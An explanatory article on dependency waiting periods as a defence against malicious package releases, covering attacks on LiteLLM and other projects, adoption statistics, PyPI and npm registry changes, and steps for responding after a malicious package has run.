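Waiting periods began as protection against broken updates. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports that the update tool Renovate introduced one in 2019 because npm lets publishers withdraw a package within 72 hours, which could break the builds of anyone who had already adopted it. The waiting periods introduced in 2025 and 2026 were meant to stop malware. npm, pnpm, Yarn, Bun and uv all have one.

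The protection a delay on new releases gives depends on which tool enforces it. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to a project's dependencies, can delay its proposals, but this doesn't affect a developer who runs an unpinned installation by hand. A minimum release age set in the installer covers that case and transitive dependencies. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package managers need to cool down*, relays a proposal for every tool to support a single machine-wide setting. Such a setting could have protected McMahon from his plugin, and it would cover the packages that coding agents install.

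Researchers have spotted recent attacks within minutes, reportedly about 11 for Tensorlake and 18 for PyTorch Lightning. According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), a researcher reported the malicious LiteLLM release to the company after 27 minutes in October, and several security companies had found it within six.

A waiting period has to last until a malicious release is removed, which can be much later than when it is detected. PyPI quarantined the October release after about 1 hour 43 minutes, and the delay was longer in March. According to Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026), the company's tools blocked both malicious versions within seconds. If so, its customers were protected, but everyone else could install the package for another two and a half hours.

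Even these delays are short compared with the usual waiting periods. Datadog Security Labs calculates that a 12-hour wait would have blocked the attacks on Axios and Nx, and says that one week is commonly recommended. A developer who installed LiteLLM afresh once a week had a 2.5% chance of getting a malicious version, and even a one-day wait would have cut that to zero.

Nesbitt reports that William Woodruff, who argued for waiting periods in November 2025, examined ten older supply-chain attacks and found that eight had exposure windows of less than a week, so a one-week wait would probably have stopped those eight. No waiting period that developers would tolerate would have stopped the xz and SolarWinds backdoors, which went unnoticed for too long.

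The best evidence from an AI laboratory is OpenAI's conclusion that its new package settings, including a minimum release age, would have kept the Mini Shai-Hulud worm off the two devices it infected.

### Does someone else have to install it first?

Waiting before installing a new release seems to depend on other people installing it first and being attacked. If everyone waited a week, perhaps nobody would notice the malware until the week was over, and everyone would then install it at the same time. Willison (2026), a software developer who calls waiting periods probably the best current defence, describes them as a hope that "someone else" will spot the attack. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) doubts that they are a real solution and concedes only that they are easy.

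Waiting before installing new releases should still largely work if every developer does it, because scanners download releases from the registry and examine them without anyone having to install them first. Scanners would also have more time to find malware before developers installed it. Researchers found the malware in Lightning and in October's LiteLLM release within half an hour, even though neither ran during installation and the LiteLLM malware was compiled.

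It is less clear that a waiting period would have stopped the March attack. Sonatype may have detected the malware almost at once, but McMahon, a victim, alerted PyPI, and only after a lucky crash. If everyone had waited before installing, PyPI might have heard later. The defence would have worked only if PyPI had still heard within the waiting period. That seems likely if a commercial scanner had already flagged the files, but it depends on companies reporting what they find to the registry.

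Attackers may also adapt to waiting periods. Datadog expects patient ones to delay their malware until the period has passed, and notes that code that doesn't run on installation takes longer to discover. Delayed malware can evade a scanner that runs a package for a few minutes, but it is harder to hide from one that reads the code, because the code is there from the first day. To beat a seven-day wait, an attacker therefore has to write malware that no scanner detects for a week, which is much harder than writing malware that works for an hour.

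### The cost of late fixes

Developers who delay installing new versions also delay getting the security fixes in them. After the March attack on LiteLLM, *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* gave LiteLLM 1.82.6 as an example of a version to pin. That version was free of malware, but LiteLLM later disclosed that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had the SQL injection flaw that attackers went on to exploit. A team that followed the example and never changed the pin would have avoided the TeamPCP attack, but anyone who could reach its gateway could have exploited the flaw.

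AI makes delaying updates riskier, because it helps attackers exploit a flaw soon after the patch is public. CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with the SQL flaw, less than half the length of a seven-day wait.

Tools that delay updates usually exempt security fixes. Dependabot now waits three days by default, but SecurityWeek reports that the delay doesn't apply to security updates. GitHub chose three days to avoid most attacks without holding dependencies back longer than necessary. The exemption requires a published vulnerability, so an attacker can't bypass the delay just by describing a malicious release as urgent.

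Exemptions don't cover a fix with no advisory, which looks like any other release and has to wait. The wait is less dangerous if attackers don't know about the flaw either. LiteLLM released the fix for the SQL flaw before it published the advisory, so part of any waiting period would have passed before the public learned of the flaw. With LiteLLM's new private registry, public users will have little or no time between the fix and the advisory for the most severe flaws, so an exemption will matter more to them.

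Some developers exempt particular packages instead. Tanaka and colleagues found projects that accepted new versions of cryptographic libraries immediately to get fixes quickly. This leaves these projects exposed if an attacker takes over one of those libraries.

Sonatype makes a broader objection in *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy*. It argues that developers will find ways around a rule that makes every release wait, and that they should instead ask which releases deserve trust. Sonatype sells a product that makes that judgement, and the two approaches don't conflict, since waiting gives scanners time to assess new releases. But Sonatype is right that developers will be tempted to turn off a waiting period, for example when they need a feature that came out that morning.

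Waiting before installing new releases is worthwhile for most packages, because few releases contain an urgent fix and an exemption lets publicly disclosed fixes through. An internet-facing gateway such as LiteLLM is the hardest case, because attackers have both poisoned its releases and exploited its flaws. Its operators need someone who reads the advisories and can override the wait the same day.

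### How many projects wait

Tanaka and colleagues examined 1,462 projects that used Dependabot, drawn from the 10,000 GitHub projects with the most stars. Of these, 135 (9.2%) adopted a waiting period between July 2025, when the feature became generally available, and the end of April 2026.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Projects that adopted a waiting period | 135 of 1,462 (9.2%) |
| Projects written mainly in Python that did | 37 of 241 (15.4%) |
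| Configurations for pip packages that had one | 22 of 162 (13.6%) |
| Configurations for npm packages that had one | 38 of 361 (10.5%) |
| General delays set to exactly seven days | 157 of 244 (64.3%) |

Adoption of the setting grew fastest in March and April 2026, around the time of the attacks on LiteLLM and Axios, though the study can't show that the attacks were the reason. Of the 92 projects whose motive was clear, 83 mentioned security. In 43 cases, developers adopted the setting in response to a warning from an automated checker. None of the 135 projects dropped it altogether.

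These figures don't show how many projects wait today, because GitHub introduced its three-day default after the study ended. They are also of little use for judging AI projects, because Tanaka and colleagues did not separate those from the rest. The closest evidence for AI projects is about pinning. PyPI's estimate for the March attack suggests that nearly half of LiteLLM installations were unpinned.

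### What the registries have changed

PyPI's main emergency measure is quarantine, which stops installers from fetching a project while administrators investigate. It works quickly, but only after someone reports the malware and an administrator responds. In March, this took even longer for Telnyx (3 hours 42 minutes) than for LiteLLM, according to a summary of PyPI's report by the security consultancy lilMONSTER (2026). Quarantine doesn't affect copies in private registries, caches or Docker images.

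In July 2026 PyPI also limited when publishers can add files to a release, closing a route that attackers had apparently not yet found. A Python release can consist of several files for different systems, so an attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a version that had been out for years. Someone who had pinned that version, but not its hashes, might then have installed the new file. A waiting period could also have failed if the installer judged age by the version rather than the file.

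PyPI now rejects new files for a release after 14 days (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The idea dates from January 2024, but it stalled because some projects added files to old releases to support new versions of Python. The attacks on LiteLLM and Telnyx revived it. PyPI's staff then checked the 15,000 most popular packages and found that only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. They merged the change on 8 July.

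The rule would not have affected any of the five attacks in the table, since each attacker published a new version. It also still allows extra files to be added to a release for its first two weeks, and PyPI advises users not to rely on the rule yet because installers cannot check whether a release is closed. But it makes pinning to an old version safer for the many people who don't use hashes.

npm has concentrated on publishing tokens. In late 2025 GitHub, which owns the registry, limited new publishing tokens to 90 days and revoked the old kind, which never expired. This prevents a forgotten token from working for years. It would do little against attackers like TeamPCP, who used LiteLLM's PyPI token within five days at most. Nor would it have helped Tensorlake, whose own workflow published the malware.

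### After a malicious package has run

After a malicious package is removed, the attacker still has the secrets it stole, and each secret works until its owner revokes it. G DATA (2026), a German security company, warns that attackers may wait before using stolen credentials, so a week without signs of misuse doesn't mean they are safe. The malware may also have left other software running. According to TecnoAndroid, the October LiteLLM malware started a separate program that checked every hour for new code to run.

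The first step is to isolate the machine, and the usual way of checking for a package can make things worse. IT-Administrator passes on LiteLLM's advice not to begin by running pip, because pip is a Python program and starting it would have started the malware again. After that, a sensible order of work is as follows:

1. **Isolate.** Disconnect the machine or stop the container, and remove the malicious files without starting Python.
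2. **Rebuild.** Create a new environment from a version known to be clean, which for the October attack was 1.106.2, and clear any caches that could bring the malicious one back.
3. **Replace every secret the machine could reach.** Revoke the old ones, and put the new ones only on clean machines.
4. **Check for later use.** Look through the records of cloud accounts, source repositories and AI providers for activity that nobody in the organisation can explain.

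G DATA puts revoking credentials first, which is reasonable for most malware because attackers may test stolen keys within hours. But revoking a token could cause the Tensorlake malware to wipe the victim's files, so it is safer to disconnect the machine first. Disconnecting takes minutes, and the victim can then start revoking credentials from another computer without waiting for the machine to be rebuilt. Comet replaced its build credentials within hours of learning about the March attack, before it had finished investigating.

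It can be hard to tell which machines need this treatment. LiteLLM warned that not finding the October malware's files did not prove a system was clean. Menow's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that an entry for `latest` in a deployment file doesn't show which Docker image ran. A team has to compare the launch time and the image's exact hash with those LiteLLM published.

Dholakia and Jaffer advised anyone who had imported the poisoned Mistral SDK to treat every secret on the machine as compromised, including cloud credentials and GitHub tokens unrelated to Mistral. Creating new keys isn't enough if the old ones still work, as Cline's developers learned in February.

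OpenAI responded in roughly this order in May. It isolated the affected systems and accounts, ended the users' sessions, replaced all the credentials in the affected repositories and temporarily restricted the workflows that deploy its code. It then looked for signs of misuse.

A victim that publishes packages must also check that it isn't passing the attack on. After the March attack, LiteLLM's founders paused new releases, checked the last 20 versions for signs of tampering and had an outside security firm review the result. They also deleted about 6,000 open branches from their repositories, because an intruder could have left code in any of them for the pipeline to run.
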